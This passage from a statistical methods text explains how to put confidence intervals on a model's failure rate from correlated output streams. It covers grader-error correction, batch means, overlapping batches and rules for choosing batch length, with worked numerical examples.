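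The standard error depends heavily on which outputs people review. Skalnes and Oberst study an estimator that starts from the machine's label for every item and corrects it with the disagreements found in a human-labelled sample, each divided by its item's probability of selection. Suppose the grader has read all million outputs and people can review 10,000. With a uniform sample, the standard error for the true realised rate is about 0.00033, slightly worse than using the human labels alone, because this grader makes mistakes about as often as the model fails. If people instead review 400 of the 1,899 outputs the grader marked as failures and 9,600 of the unmarked ones, the standard error falls to about 0.00011. That figure is rough, because most of the remaining error comes from failures the grader missed, and the 9,600 unmarked outputs contain only about one of those on average.

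Dobi and colleagues draw their validation items from the same probability design as the main sample, because graders may do worse on risky content than on ordinary content and a convenience sample could therefore mislead. The team normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but corrects it when false positives reach roughly a tenth of the measured rate or when the gap between machine and human labels approaches the smallest change they want to detect. Human labels also contain errors. In the team's tests, a majority vote of three reviewers agreed noticeably better with expert judgments than a single reviewer did, so a correction based on single reviews would replace some of the grader's mistakes with the reviewers' own.

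## Batch means: an interval from one correlated stream

The correct intervals for the running example used a σ² computed from the chain's transition probabilities. An operator has only the grades and must estimate σ² from them. Estimating every autocovariance and adding them up, as the definition suggests, gives zero for any stream. Because p is unknown, the usual estimates measure deviations from p̂, and those deviations sum to zero. The total γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₙ₋₁) is the square of that sum divided by n. Stopping after the first few lags gives a usable estimate, but someone must choose where to stop. Schmeiser (2004), in *Simulation Output Analysis*, points out that the errors in the estimated autocorrelations also tend to have the same sign, so they accumulate.

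Batch means does not require estimating the correlation at each lag. An operator can cut one long stream into twenty consecutive pieces and measure the spread of their failure rates. This substitutes for replaying Monday twenty times, which is impossible but would show how far a day's failure rate moves by chance, including the effect of any dependence between outputs.

The idea comes from computer simulation. Nelson (2004), in *Stochastic Simulation Research in Management Science*, traces it to Conway, Johnson and Maxwell (1959), in *Some Problems of Digital Systems Simulation*, and to Conway's later paper *Some Tactical Problems in Digital Simulation* (1963). Researchers can run a simulation as often as they like, but each run starts from an artificial state, such as an empty queue, so they have to discard its opening stretch. With one long run, they discard only one such stretch. Because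 the outputs of that run are correlated, Conway and his co-authors proposed dividing it into batches and computing the error from the batch averages. The operator of a live service has a simpler reason to use batches, since there is only ever one run.

### The procedure

From here on, b is the number of batches and no longer a transition probability.

1. Cut the n outputs, in order of arrival, into b consecutive batches of m outputs each. If b does not divide n, drop the few left over and take n to be bm.
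2. Compute the failure rate in each batch. Call these batch means Y₁, …, Y_b. Their average is the running failure rate p̂.
3. Compute the sample variance of the batch means, S² = [(Y₁ − p̂)² + … + (Y_b − p̂)²] / (b − 1). The estimate of the long-run variance is σ̂² = mS².
4. Report p̂ ± t × S/√b, where t is the 97.5% point of Student's t distribution with b − 1 degrees of freedom.

The last step treats the b batch means as independent measurements of the same quantity, so the standard error of their average is S/√b. This equals σ̂/√n, which gives the interval the same form as before, except that σ is estimated and the multiplier is slightly above 1.96.

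Suppose that, in the running example, 20 batches of 50,000 outputs contain these numbers of failures: 12, 85, 41, 60, 23, 97, 38, 5, 71, 52, 110, 29, 46, 66, 18, 34, 90, 57, 8 and 58. The total is 1,000, so p̂ is 0.001. If failures were unrelated, the standard deviation would be about 7 per batch, and nearly all the counts would lie between 36 and 64. The standard deviation of these counts is 30.3. Dividing by 50,000 gives S = 0.000606, and dividing again by √20 gives a standard error of 0.000136. With 19 degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.093, so the interval is 0.001 ± 0.00028, or 0.00072 to 0.00128. The estimated inflation factor, σ̂²/γ₀, is 18.4. The calculation did not use the true inflation factor of 19, the length of the runs or the fact that the stream came from a Markov chain.

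These counts are invented but typical. If the batch means were exactly normal, the half-width would average about 0.000285 over many such streams, compared with 0.00027 for an operator who knew σ and 0.00006 for the independent-samples interval.

The procedure also works for an operator who grades a random sample of the traffic and wants an interval for the long-run mean. The operator batches the graded outputs in order of arrival. The spread among the batch means includes both the error from grading only a sample and the variation in the traffic, so the operator doesn't need to know τ or the fraction graded. The order matters because shuffling the log would spread each burst across all the batches and give roughly the independent-samples interval.

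### Why long batches behave like independent measurements

Neighbouring outputs are correlated, even when they fall in different batches. But only outputs near a boundary have close neighbours in the adjacent batch, and they make up a small part of a long batch.

In the running example, the covariance between the failure counts of two adjacent batches rises with batch length m until it levels off at 90γ₀, while the variance of each count keeps growing by about 19γ₀ per added output. The correlation between adjacent batch means is therefore about 90/(19m) once m is well above the length of a run. The correlation is 0.9 for batches of one output, 0.52 for batches of ten, 0.05 for a hundred and 0.0001 for 50,000. Non-adjacent batches are practically uncorrelated at these longer lengths.

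In *Margin Certificates for Voting Classifiers under Mixing Dependence*, Habib and Shihab describe how to separate batches more cleanly by leaving out the first part of each one. If the resulting gap is long compared with the dependence, it can limit the total effect of the leftover correlation to any small amount the analyst chooses. The method needs batches so long that such a gap would remove only a negligible share of the data. With batches that long, there is little reason to leave anything out, and Habib and Shihab kept all the outputs in their own experiments.

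Long batches also have approximately normal means, by the central limit theorem. *Convergence properties of the batch means method for simulation output analysis* (2001) reports that in many simulations the batch means become nearly normal at much shorter batch lengths than they need to become nearly independent. When failures are rare, the means can become nearly independent first. In the running example, batches of 1,000 outputs have a correlation of only 0.005, but about 90% of them contain no failures, so their means are far from normal. Even a batch of 50,000 contains only about five runs of failures, and its mean is still noticeably skewed.

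For the interval to be valid, the stream has to meet some conditions. Su, Pasupathy and colleagues (2023), in *Overlapping Batch Confidence Intervals on Statistical Functionals Constructed from Time Series*, set out the usual ones:

- The stream is stationary, so that all batches measure the same p.
- Dependence fades with distance. Formally, for any event in the past and any event far enough in the future, the probability that both happen approaches the product of their probabilities. Statisticians call this strong mixing.
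- The running failure rate satisfies a central limit theorem with a finite, positive σ.

Using a fixed number of long batches requires a stronger version of the third condition, a functional central limit theorem. This extends the ordinary theorem from the total at the end of the stream to the whole path of the running total, which, after centring and rescaling, must approach Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The movements of Brownian motion over separate stretches of time are independent and normal. A batch mean measures how far the path moved during one batch, so in the limit the batch means are also independent and normal.

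None of these conditions involves Markov chains, bursts or users, which is much of the method's appeal for traffic that nobody knows how to model. But they exclude a model update in the middle of the stream and correlations that fade so slowly that σ² does not exist.

### Bias and variance of the estimate

Although long batches are nearly independent, σ̂² has a small bias. The mean of k outputs has variance (σ² + G/k)/k, apart from smaller terms, where G is the bias constant. Each batch mean therefore has variance (σ² + G/m)/m, and p̂ has variance (σ² + G/n)/n. Because S² measures the spread of the batch means around p̂, its expected value is b/(b − 1) times the difference between these two variances. Multiplying by m and simplifying gives

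E[σ̂²] ≈ σ² + G(b + 1)/(bm)

Alexopoulos, Goldsman and Wilson (2011), in *Overlapping Batch Means*, give this result with an error term of order 1/m². Positive correlations make G negative, so σ̂² is too small on average and the interval is too narrow. The bias depends mainly on the batch length, since (b + 1)/b is close to 1 unless there are very few batches. In the running example, G is −180γ₀, and with 20 batches of 50,000 the bias is about −0.004γ₀, or 0.02% of σ².

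Random error is a much larger problem. As the batches grow, the distribution of σ̂² approaches σ² times a chi-square variable with b − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by b − 1. Its variance is

Var(σ̂²) ≈ 2σ⁴/(b − 1)

If the batch means are normal, σ̂² from 20 batches has a standard deviation of 32% of σ². In the running example, the batches' skewness and long tail raise this to about 40%. Longer batches reduce the bias, but with a fixed amount of data they leave fewer batches, which increases the variance. The next section gives a formula for the batch length that best balances the two.

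When there are many batches, σ̂² is approximately normal. *Estimating accuracy of the MCMC variance estimator* (2019) proves this for Markov chains, so an analyst can estimate the uncertainty in the interval's width. With 200 batches, for example, the relative standard error would be about 10% for σ̂² and about 5% for the width.

### A valid interval without a consistent estimate

Suppose the operator keeps 20 batches while the stream grows from a million outputs to a billion. The batches get a thousand times longer and the bias disappears, but the variance of σ̂² stays at 2σ⁴/19. So σ̂² is not consistent, meaning that it does not converge to σ² however much data arrives.

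Glynn and Whitt (1990), in *Estimating the Asymptotic Variance with Batch Means*, proved that no formula applied to a fixed number of batch means can estimate σ² consistently for all streams that satisfy the functional central limit theorem. Their proof uses the ideal case in which the batch means are exactly independent and normal. Multiplying each batch mean's deviation from p by √m then gives 20 independent draws from a normal distribution with variance σ². A longer stream still gives only 20 draws from the same distribution, so it adds no information about σ².

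The proof compares two possible values of σ², say 1 and 4. A consistent formula would have to approach 1 on data from the first distribution and 4 on data from the second. But both distributions spread their probability over all possible sets of 20 numbers, so the formula would have to approach both 1 and 4 on the same sets, which is impossible.

This seems to undermine the interval, whose width depends on σ̂. It doesn't, because a valid interval needs only the right distribution for the ratio

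T = (p̂ − p) / (S/√b)

In the limit, the numerator is σ/√n times a standard normal variable, and the denominator is σ/√n times the square root of a chi-square variable divided by its degrees of freedom. The unknown σ cancels, so the ratio's limiting distribution is Student's t with b − 1 degrees of freedom. The multiplier from that distribution therefore gives 95% coverage in the limit. The same cancellation makes it possible to compute a t interval from 20 laboratory measurements without knowing their true variance.

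Su and colleagues use this distinction to classify methods. "Consistent" methods estimate σ ever more accurately and can then use the normal multiplier of 1.96. "Cancellation" methods leave σ uncertain and compensate with a larger multiplier. The larger multiplier is essential when there are few batches. With five, an interval that used 1.96 instead of the correct 2.78 would cover the truth 88% of the time.

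With 20 batches, cancelling σ makes the interval about 5% wider on average than it would be if the operator knew σ, which is equivalent to losing a tenth of the data. The width also varies from one stream to the next, with a standard deviation of about 16% of the average. In the running example, with normal batch means, the half-width would fall between 0.00020 and 0.00038 on 95% of days, so an operator who sees the error bar shrink by a third overnight shouldn't conclude that the failures have become less clustered. More traffic narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the relative variation in its width.

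An operator can get consistency by letting both the number and the length of the batches grow. *Large-Sample Results for Batch Means* shows that the bias and variance of σ̂² then both go to zero. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo* calls this version "consistent batch means" when it is applied to long correlated simulations, which statisticians use to compute averages they can't calculate directly. The arithmetic is the same, except that the number and length of the batches follow a rule that depends on n. Habib and Shihab use batches of about n^(2/3) outputs, so a million outputs make 100 batches of 10,000. In their simulations, the average width of the resulting interval was always within 10% of the average width of an interval computed from the true σ.

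Whether the method is consistent in this sense matters little for a single day's interval, because the operator has one n and one number of batches. It matters more when the operator keeps collecting data until the interval is narrow enough, because random variation in the width then affects when collection stops.

### How many batches to use

According to Nelson (2011), in *Thirty Years of “Batch Size Effects”*, Conway thought in 1963 that it was rarely worthwhile to form more than 20 batches, no matter how much data there was. Others later tried to form as many as they could, since more batches mean more degrees of freedom. Nelson also describes a widely used algorithm that Fishman published in 1978. It starts with batches of a single output, tests whether adjacent batch means are correlated, and doubles the batch length until the test no longer finds a correlation. If fewer than eight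 batches remain, it reports failure.

In *Batch Size Effects in the Analysis of Simulation Output* (1982), Schmeiser supposed that any given stream has a largest safe number of batches, up to which the batch means are effectively independent and normal. Nobody knows this number, and exceeding it damages coverage, so he asked how much an analyst loses by staying well below it.

Below the limit, coverage is correct for any number of batches, so the choice affects only the interval's width and stability. Schmeiser measured both in units of the true standard error, σ/√n. In those units they depend only on the number of batches, so one table applies to every stream and sample size. The table below converts some of the values that Nelson reproduces into half-widths for the running example. The row for 20 batches comes from the same formula.

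| Number of batches | Batch length | Average half-width in true standard errors | Average half-width | Variation of the half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500,000 | 10.1 | 0.00139 | 76% |
| 5 | 200,000 | 2.61 | 0.00036 | 36% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2.20 | 0.00030 | 24% |
| 20 | 50,000 | 2.07 | 0.00028 | 16% |
| 30 | 33,333 | 2.03 | 0.00028 | 13% |
| 61 | 16,393 | 1.99 | 0.00027 | 9% |
| No limit | n/a | 1.96 | 0.00027 | 0% |

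The last column is the standard deviation of the half-width as a percentage of its average. With two batches, the average half-width is larger than the failure rate. Going from two batches to ten reduces the average half-width by almost four fifths, and going from ten to any larger number reduces it by at most another 11%. Schmeiser concluded that the losses are large below 10 batches and small above 30, and that practitioners should seldom make much effort to exceed 30. The textbook slides *Batch Means* (2006) recommend 64 batches, which would narrow the interval by about 2% compared with 30.

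Nelson warns against reading this as advice always to use 30 batches. A short stream may have no safe number of batches, not even two. The result also doesn't show whether the interval is narrow enough to be useful, which depends mainly on the amount of data.

Schmeiser's argument works well for live traffic, where an operator may not know how long bursts last. Using 20 batches where 60 might have been safe makes the interval only about 4% wider. The opposite mistake, using 60 where only 20 were safe, could do far more harm by reducing coverage.

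Checking for leftover correlation takes more batches than computing the interval. With 20 batch means, an estimated correlation between neighbours has a standard error of about 0.22, so a true correlation of 0.3 would usually go undetected. If that correlation decayed geometrically with the distance between batches, it would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 85%. *On coverage probability, independence and normality is batch means algorithms* compares two tests and suggests using perhaps 100 batches or more. The online textbook chapter *The Batch Means Method* recommends more than 100 for testing and 10 to 30 for the interval. An operator can do both by testing 200 short batches and then merging them into 20 long ones.

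Even a well-powered test can miss the dependence if its first batches are too short. In the stream of 1,000 interleaved users from the first section, the correlation between adjacent outputs is too small to detect, although the inflation factor is 19. Fishman's algorithm tests that correlation first, so it would usually stop at a batch length of one and return essentially the independent-samples interval.

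### Batches shorter than the bursts

When a burst runs across several batches, it raises the failure rate in all of them. The batch means are then more alike than independent measurements would be, so their spread understates the error in p̂. The table shows this effect in the running example, where runs of failures average ten outputs. The calculations use the normal approximation and treat σ̂² as equal to its average.

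| Batch length | Number of batches | Average estimate of τ | Half-width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.00006 | 35% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 7.3 | 0.00017 | 77% |
| 20 | 50,000 | 11.1 | 0.00021 | 87% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 17.2 | 0.00026 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 18.8 | 0.00027 | 95% |
| 50,000 | 20 | 19.0 | 0.00028 | 95% |

Batches of one output give the same interval as treating the outputs as independent samples. Batches as long as the average run capture only about 38% of the variance, partly because the batch boundaries split many runs and partly because the longest runs contribute most of the variance. Batches must be about ten times as long as the average run for the interval's coverage to be nearly right.

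The relevant length of a burst is the distance in the stream from its first output to its last, including the unrelated outputs in between. Interleaving 1,000 users makes each burst about 1,000 times longer. Batches of 1,000 outputs, which were ample for a single user, would then give an average τ of 1.9 and coverage of 46%. Even 20 batches of 50,000 would give an average τ of 15.2 instead of 19, and coverage of about 92%.

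Habib and Shihab observed the same effect in real data. A fixed group of nine models classified people's physical activities from smartphone accelerometer readings, with an error rate of 3.9%. The errors clustered because successive readings overlapped, each activity lasted about 25 readings, and the models did much worse on some people than on others. The test data contained about 327 readings per person, and the researchers resampled it person by person to create 400 longer streams. With 2,000 readings, their rule gave batches of 166, about half of one person's data, and the nominal 95% interval covered the true rate 78% of the time. Coverage rose to 92% with 8,000 readings and to 95% with 20,000, where batches of 740 spanned more than two people. The independent-samples interval covered the true rate 38% of the time with 2,000 readings and 35% with 20,000.

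This is encouraging evidence that the method works on errors whose dependence nobody designed. But the experiment was easier than live monitoring in one respect. It resampled whole people, so no dependence lasted beyond a person's last reading, whereas live traffic has no such limit. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million outputs a day, the failure probability drifted slowly, with a correlation that fell by a factor of e each day. Hour-long batches would each contain more than four million outputs, yet their spread would include only about 2% of the variance that this drift adds to the long-run mean. Day-long batches would include 37% and week-long batches 86%, so 20 adequate batches would take most of a year.

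## Overlapping batches and the choice of batch length

If a stream holds only 20 adequate batches, the estimate of σ² has a standard deviation of about a third of σ². Cutting the stream into more, shorter batches would reduce that error but increase the estimate's bias. Meketon and Schmeiser (1984), in *Overlapping Batch Means: Something for Nothing?*, proposed keeping the batches long and letting them overlap. This lowers the variance of the estimate by about a third and leaves its bias almost unchanged.

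### Sliding a batch along the stream

The ordinary method starts a new batch every m outputs. The overlapping method starts one at every output, so a stream of n outputs contains n − m + 1 batches of length m. Let Zⱼ be the failure rate in outputs j to j + m − 1. The overlapping estimate of σ² is

σ̂² = nm / [(n − m + 1)(n − m)] × [(Z₁ − p̂)² + (Z₂ − p̂)² + … + (Zₙ₋ₘ₊₁ − p̂)²]

The scaling constant has two parts. Dividing by n − m + 1 turns the sum into an average. If the outputs were independent, each squared deviation would have expected value σ²(1/m − 1/n), and multiplying by nm/(n − m) converts this to σ². From here on, b still stands for n/m, the number of batch lengths that fit into the stream, but the number of overlapping batches is much larger.

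*Overlapping Batches for Variance Reduction in Optimality Gap Estimation in Stochastic Programming* (Love and Bayraksan, 2009) illustrates the idea with 12 observations and batches of four. Suppose the 12 labels are 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0, a single run of three failures. The nine overlapping batches are as follows.

| First output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
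| Labels | 0001 | 0011 | 0111 | 1110 | 1100 | 1000 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| Failures | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The failure rate is 0.25, or one failure per batch. The ordinary method uses only the batches that start at outputs 1, 5 and 9. These contain 1, 2 and 0 failures, which gives an estimate of 0.25 for σ². For the overlapping method, the squared deviations of all nine counts from 1 add up to 13. Dividing this sum by 16 converts it from counts to rates, and multiplying by the scaling constant, 48/72, gives an estimate of 0.54.

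If the run of failures moves one place to the right, the ordinary batches contain 0, 3 and 0 failures, and their estimate triples to 0.75. The overlapping estimate is still 0.54. The position of the batch boundaries relative to a burst is a matter of chance, and the overlapping method averages over nearly all the possible positions.

Each batch differs from the previous one by only two outputs, so a program can keep a running count of failures, adding the label that enters and subtracting the one that leaves. The work then grows in proportion to n and hardly depends on m. Recomputing each batch from scratch would take about 48 billion additions for a million outputs and batches of 50,000. When failures are rare, the program can also skip most updates to the count. In the running example the count changes only about 2,000 times, once when each of the 1,000 failures enters the batch and once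 when it leaves, so a list of the failures' positions is enough to compute the estimate.

### The link to autocovariances

The previous section set aside the direct approach of adding up estimated autocovariances because it requires choosing the lag at which to stop. Using overlapping batches is a way of making that choice.

Write dₜ = Xₜ − p̂ for the deviation of one label from the running failure rate, and γ̂ₖ for the sum of all products dₜdₜ₊ₖ divided by n, which is the usual estimate of γₖ. Squaring a batch's deviation produces a product for every pair of outputs in the batch. Two outputs k places apart lie together in m − k of the overlapping batches, unless they are near an end of the stream. Collecting the products by distance gives

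σ̂² ≈ γ̂₀ + 2[(1 − 1/m)γ̂₁ + (1 − 2/m)γ̂₂ + … + (1/m)γ̂ₘ₋₁]

The weights fall linearly from 1 at lag zero to 0 at lag m. Statisticians call this pattern the Bartlett kernel or Bartlett window, and econometricians call the weighted sum the Newey–West estimator. If software asks for a maximum lag L, the corresponding batch length is L + 1. An operator whose statistics package has Newey–West standard errors but not batch means can therefore get nearly the same interval by regressing the failure indicator on a constant.

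The two estimators differ in how they treat the ends of the stream and the error in p̂. The weighted sum does not correct for that error, so it is too small on average by a fraction of about 1/b. The shortfall is 5% when the stream is 20 batch lengths long and negligible when it is thousands long. Computing the weighted sum lag by lag also takes about nm steps, as Schmeiser points out, while sliding a batch along the stream takes about n.

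The same way of counting pairs explains why overlap doesn't change the leading bias. Ordinary batches give a pair of outputs full weight if both fall in the same batch and no weight if a boundary separates them. A fraction 1 − k/m of the pairs at distance k fall in the same batch. Overlapping batches give every pair at that distance a weight of 1 − k/m. On average, both methods therefore give γₖ the same weight and lose a fraction k/m of it. Adding up the losses gives −2(γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …)/m, or G/m, which is the leading bias from the previous section. Alexopoulos and colleagues give the more exact factor for overlapping batches, G(b² + 1)/[mb(b − 1)]. With b = 20 this is 1.055 G/m, compared with 1.05 G/m for ordinary batches.

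### Two thirds of the variance

Neighbouring overlapping batches share all but one of their outputs, so their means are almost perfectly correlated. The method is still valid because it only averages the squared deviations of these means, which doesn't require them to be independent. Schmeiser makes the same point about the opposite strategy of leaving gaps between batches, which reduces the dependence between batch means but increases the variance of the estimate because fewer batches contribute to it.

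How much the extra batches help follows from a short calculation. Suppose the batches are long enough for their means to be nearly normal. Two batches offset by a fraction u of their length share a fraction 1 − u of their outputs, and their means have a correlation of about 1 − u. When two normal variables have correlation r, the squares of their deviations have correlation r², which is (1 − u)² here. With b separate batches, the average squared deviation, scaled to estimate σ², has a variance of about 2σ⁴/b. When the batch slides smoothly, each squared deviation is also correlated with those up to one batch length away on either side, and the variance becomes

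(2σ⁴/b) × ∫ (1 − |u|)² du = (2σ⁴/b) × 2/3 = 4σ⁴/(3b)

where u runs from −1 to 1. For large b this is two thirds of the variance of the ordinary estimate. Alexopoulos and colleagues quote an exact formula, due to Damerdji, that also allows for the estimation of p. With b = 20, it gives the overlapping estimate a standard deviation of 27% of σ², compared with 32% for ordinary batches.

The calculation assumes normal batch means, and the gain from overlap is smaller when failures are rare. The running example contains only about 100 runs of failures, and chance variation in their lengths alone gives σ̂² a standard deviation of about 24% at any reasonable batch length. Overlap does not reduce this variation. When it is combined with the figures above, overlap lowers the total standard deviation from about 40% to 36%.

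A small amount of overlap provides most of the gain. Flegal and Jones (2010), in *Batch Means and Spectral Variance Estimators in Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, credit this observation to Welch and give the example of batches of 64 that start at every sixteenth observation. If each batch starts 1/N of a batch length after the previous one, the estimator's variance is (2N² + 1)/(3N²) times its value with ordinary batches. This ratio is 75% for half-batch steps and 69% for quarter-batch steps, which achieve 75% and 94% of the possible reduction, respectively. Love and Bayraksan also extend the formula to a problem in optimisation. An operator with a million outputs could store 80 counts, one for each 12,500 outputs, and add every four consecutive counts to get 77 overlapping batches of 50,000.

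### Degrees of freedom for the interval

The interval has the same form as before, p̂ ± t × σ̂/√n, but b − 1 is no longer the right number of degrees of freedom for t. The distribution of the overlapping estimate is not exactly chi-square either, so Alexopoulos and colleagues use an approximation due to Satterthwaite. They choose the chi-square distribution whose mean and variance match those of the estimate. A chi-square variable with ν degrees of freedom, multiplied by σ²/ν, has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴/ν. Setting this variance equal to 4σ⁴/(3b) gives

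ν = 1.5b

For b = 20 that is 30 degrees of freedom, and the exact variance gives 28. The multiplier is then 2.05 instead of 2.09, and the average half-width shrinks by about 2%. The half-width also varies less between streams, with a standard deviation of 13% instead of 16%. Overlapping batches from a stream 20 batch lengths long are thus about as good as 29 ordinary batches of the same length.

Using the wrong multiplier can more than cancel this gain. Flegal and Jones simulated 2,000 autoregressive series, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus independent noise. With a fraction of 0.5, 1,000 observations and batches of about 100, the nominal 95% interval covered the true value 94.8% of the time with ordinary batches and 92.5% with overlapping ones. But they gave the overlapping interval n − m degrees of freedom, about 900, and so a multiplier of 1.96. Matching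 the variance gives about 13 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.16. With 13 degrees of freedom, an interval that uses 1.96 should cover the true value about 92.8% of the time, so the multiplier accounts for nearly all of the apparent disadvantage.

When the data span very few batch lengths, the multiplier can be computed directly from the limiting distribution instead of the chi-square approximation, and Su and colleagues provide code for this. In their experiments, which included quantities other than means, large overlapping batches with these multipliers often gave much better intervals than generic resampling methods. They say they don't yet fully understand why.

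### Removing more of the bias

The leading bias is G/m, so halving the batch length doubles it, and the combination 2σ̂²(m) − σ̂²(m/2) cancels it. *Batch size selection for variance estimators in MCMC* (Liu, Vats and Flegal, 2019) studies this estimator, called "flat-top" because its weights stay at 1 up to lag m/2 and then fall to 0. In the running example, the average inflation factor is 17.2 with batches of 100 and 15.4 with batches of 50. The combination gives 19.0, the correct value. However, it has twice the variance of the plain overlapping estimate at the same m and can occasionally be negative.

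Another family of estimators measures how far the running total inside each batch strays from a straight line between the batch's start and end, weights the departures, and squares the result. With suitable weights, the leading bias disappears. Alexopoulos, Goldsman and colleagues (2004), in *Overlapping Variance Estimators for Simulations*, apply these estimators to overlapping batches and obtain variances of about 0.8σ⁴/b, compared with 1.33σ⁴/b for overlapping batch means. *Efficient Computation of Overlapping Variance Estimators for Simulation* describes algorithms that compute them in a number of steps proportional to n. These results are for large batches, and they give no guarantee when bursts last longer than the batches.

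### The length with the smallest mean squared error

The mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, measures both costs of a given batch length. For overlapping batches it is approximately

MSE(m) = G²/m² + 4mσ⁴/(3n)

Its derivative is −2G²/m³ + 4σ⁴/(3n). Setting this to zero and solving for m gives

m* = (3G²n / (2σ⁴))^(1/3)

Flegal and Jones give the constant as 8/3 instead of 3/2, but 8/3 does not minimise the mean squared error they state and makes the batches 21% too long. The constant for ordinary batches is 1. When each method uses its best batch length, overlapping batches give a mean squared error about 24% lower than ordinary batches.

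In the running example, G/σ² is −180/19, or about −9.5, so m* is about 510. At that batch length, the bias is 180/510, or about 0.35, on an inflation factor of 19, which is about 1.9%. The variance term corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.6%.

The second of these figures is far too optimistic for rare failures, because of the 24% error from having only about 100 runs. That error is the same for all the lengths considered here, so it doesn't change which length is best, but it makes the total error vary very little around that length. The total root-mean-square error is about 24% at the best length, 26% for batches of 100 and 25% for batches of 5,000. An operator can therefore choose batches several times longer than m* with little loss of accuracy, and fewer of those batches would have no failures.

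The best batch length, m*, grows only as the cube root of n. At that length the relative bias is (2|G|/(3σ²n))^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data.

### Why coverage calls for longer batches

The batch length that minimizes the mean squared error of the σ² estimate is usually too short to give the best confidence interval. Mean squared error weights overestimates and underestimates equally, but it is mainly underestimates that reduce coverage. Mean squared error also squares the bias, so a small bias adds little to it even if that bias reduces coverage.

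Let e be the relative error in σ̂², so that e = −0.1 means an estimate 10% too low. Expanding the normal probability around the correct width shows that the coverage of a 95% interval changes by about 0.115e − 0.139e². Random errors average out in the first term and affect coverage only through the second. Bias does not average out, so a 10% underestimate on average costs more than one percentage point. If the operator uses 1.96 as the multiplier, the total loss of coverage is roughly

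0.115 × |G|/(σ²m) + 0.185 × m/n

This is smallest when m = √(0.62|G|n/σ²), which grows as the square root of n and is about 2,400 in the running example. A multiplier from the t distribution largely removes the second term. Coverage then keeps improving as the batches get longer, but the interval becomes wider and less stable. The improvement ends when there are too few batches for the approximations to hold.

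In the running example the difference is slight, because a million outputs is a long stream compared with runs of ten. Under the normal approximation, even batches of 510 give 94.8% coverage. The difference matters more when the dependence extends over more outputs. Interleaving 1,000 users multiplies G by about 1,000 and leaves σ² unchanged, so m* rises a hundredfold to about 51,000. At that length the relative bias is nearly 19%, and the interval contains the true failure rate about 92% of the time. Batches of 100,000 raise coverage to about 94% and make the interval about 10% wider on average.

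### Rules for choosing the length

The formula for m* requires σ², the quantity the operator wants to estimate, and G, which is even harder to estimate. The simplest workaround is to set the batch length to a power of n and ignore the constant. According to *Estimating accuracy of the MCMC variance estimator*, researchers have recommended n^(1/3), which minimises mean squared error, and n^(1/2), which makes the batch means approach normality fastest. The paper describes the best choice as an open problem. Its central limit theorem for σ̂² covers the square root but not the cube root. With cube-root batches, the bias shrinks no faster than the random error, so the estimates need not centre on σ².

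In practice, a batch length equal to the cube root of the sample size, without the constant, is often much too short. Flegal and Jones also simulated autoregressive series with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring values. With ordinary batches, the nominal 95% interval had the following coverage.

| Batch length | 1,000 observations | 10,000 observations | 100,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
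| n^(1/3) | 61% | 77% | 87% |
| n^(1/2) | 84% | 92% | 94% |
| n^(2/3) | 93% | 93% | 95% |

For the longest series, the batch length that minimises mean squared error is about 340. The cube root of n is 46 and the square root is 316, so the square-root rule did well partly because this process happens to have a suitable constant. For a million outputs, the cube-root rule gives a batch length of 100 and the square-root rule gives 1,000. Both work in the running example, with coverage of 94% and 95% respectively, but on the interleaved stream their coverage is only 36% and 46%.

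A pilot estimate can supply an approximate value for the missing constant. Liu and colleagues fit an autoregressive model, which predicts each value from several previous ones, to a preliminary stretch of data and calculate σ² and G from the fitted coefficients. For a stream with autocorrelation φᵏ at lag k, such as the running example, the formula reduces to m* = (6φ²n/(1 − φ²)²)^(1/3), so only φ has to be estimated. They compare this method with a nonparametric pilot, which estimates the two constants from the autocovariances without a model, and with a lag rule. Under the lag rule, the batch length is twice the lag beyond which five successive autocorrelations are all smaller than 2√(log n/n). Schmeiser describes another pilot that takes little computation, developed by Pedrosa. It calculates the overlapping estimate at two batch lengths that differ by one and infers the constant from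 the change.

Liu and colleagues tested the rules on simulations for two Bayesian models, a logistic regression for the presence of eels at 1,000 sites in New Zealand and a model of temperatures at ten weather stations. The pilots used 10,000 observations, and each result comes from 1,000 repetitions. The table shows how often nominal 90% regions for the coefficients, computed with overlapping batches, contained the true values.

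| Model and length of run | n^(1/3) | n^(1/2) | Autoregressive pilot | Nonparametric pilot | Lag rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eels, 10,000 | 28% | 72% | 73% | 72% | 72% |
| Eels, 100,000 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 86% | 83% |
| Temperatures, 10,000 | 39% | 61% | 72% | 75% | 74% |
| Temperatures, 200,000 | 55% | 81% | 84% | 86% | 82% |

None of the rules reached 90% coverage. These are joint regions for several coefficients, which are harder to get right than an interval for one failure rate, but the error is in the direction expected from the bias. Overlap made little difference. In the longest runs, non-overlapping batches of the length chosen by the same rule gave coverage within about one percentage point of these figures. The flat-top estimator helped more, raising coverage in the last row to between 85% and 88% for every rule except the cube root, which reached 63%.

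The nonparametric pilot was slightly better on the temperature model, but its estimates of the constant varied much more from run to run. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend the autoregressive pilot with ordinary batches for long runs, and flat-top estimators for shorter ones. They also found that choosing the batch length from the full run instead of a separate pilot improved coverage almost everywhere. This suits an operator, who has only one stream. In the running example, a pilot of 10,000 outputs would contain only about one run of failures.

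All these pilots depend on detecting the correlation, which is very weak between neighbouring outputs in the interleaved stream. An autoregressive model with the true neighbour correlation of 0.0009 would give batches of about two outputs. The lag rule's threshold is 0.0074 for a million outputs, so the rule would typically make no correction. Counting failures in blocks before fitting the model makes the correlation much easier to detect. With blocks of 1,000 outputs, the counts in neighbouring blocks have a correlation of about 0.44, which a thousand blocks are more than enough to detect.

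An alternative is to plot σ̂² against batch length and look for the point where it levels off. With one user at a time, the averages in the previous section level off at a batch length of about 1,000 and stay flat. The table shows the average inflation factor an operator would see with 1,000 users interleaved, and the resulting coverage.

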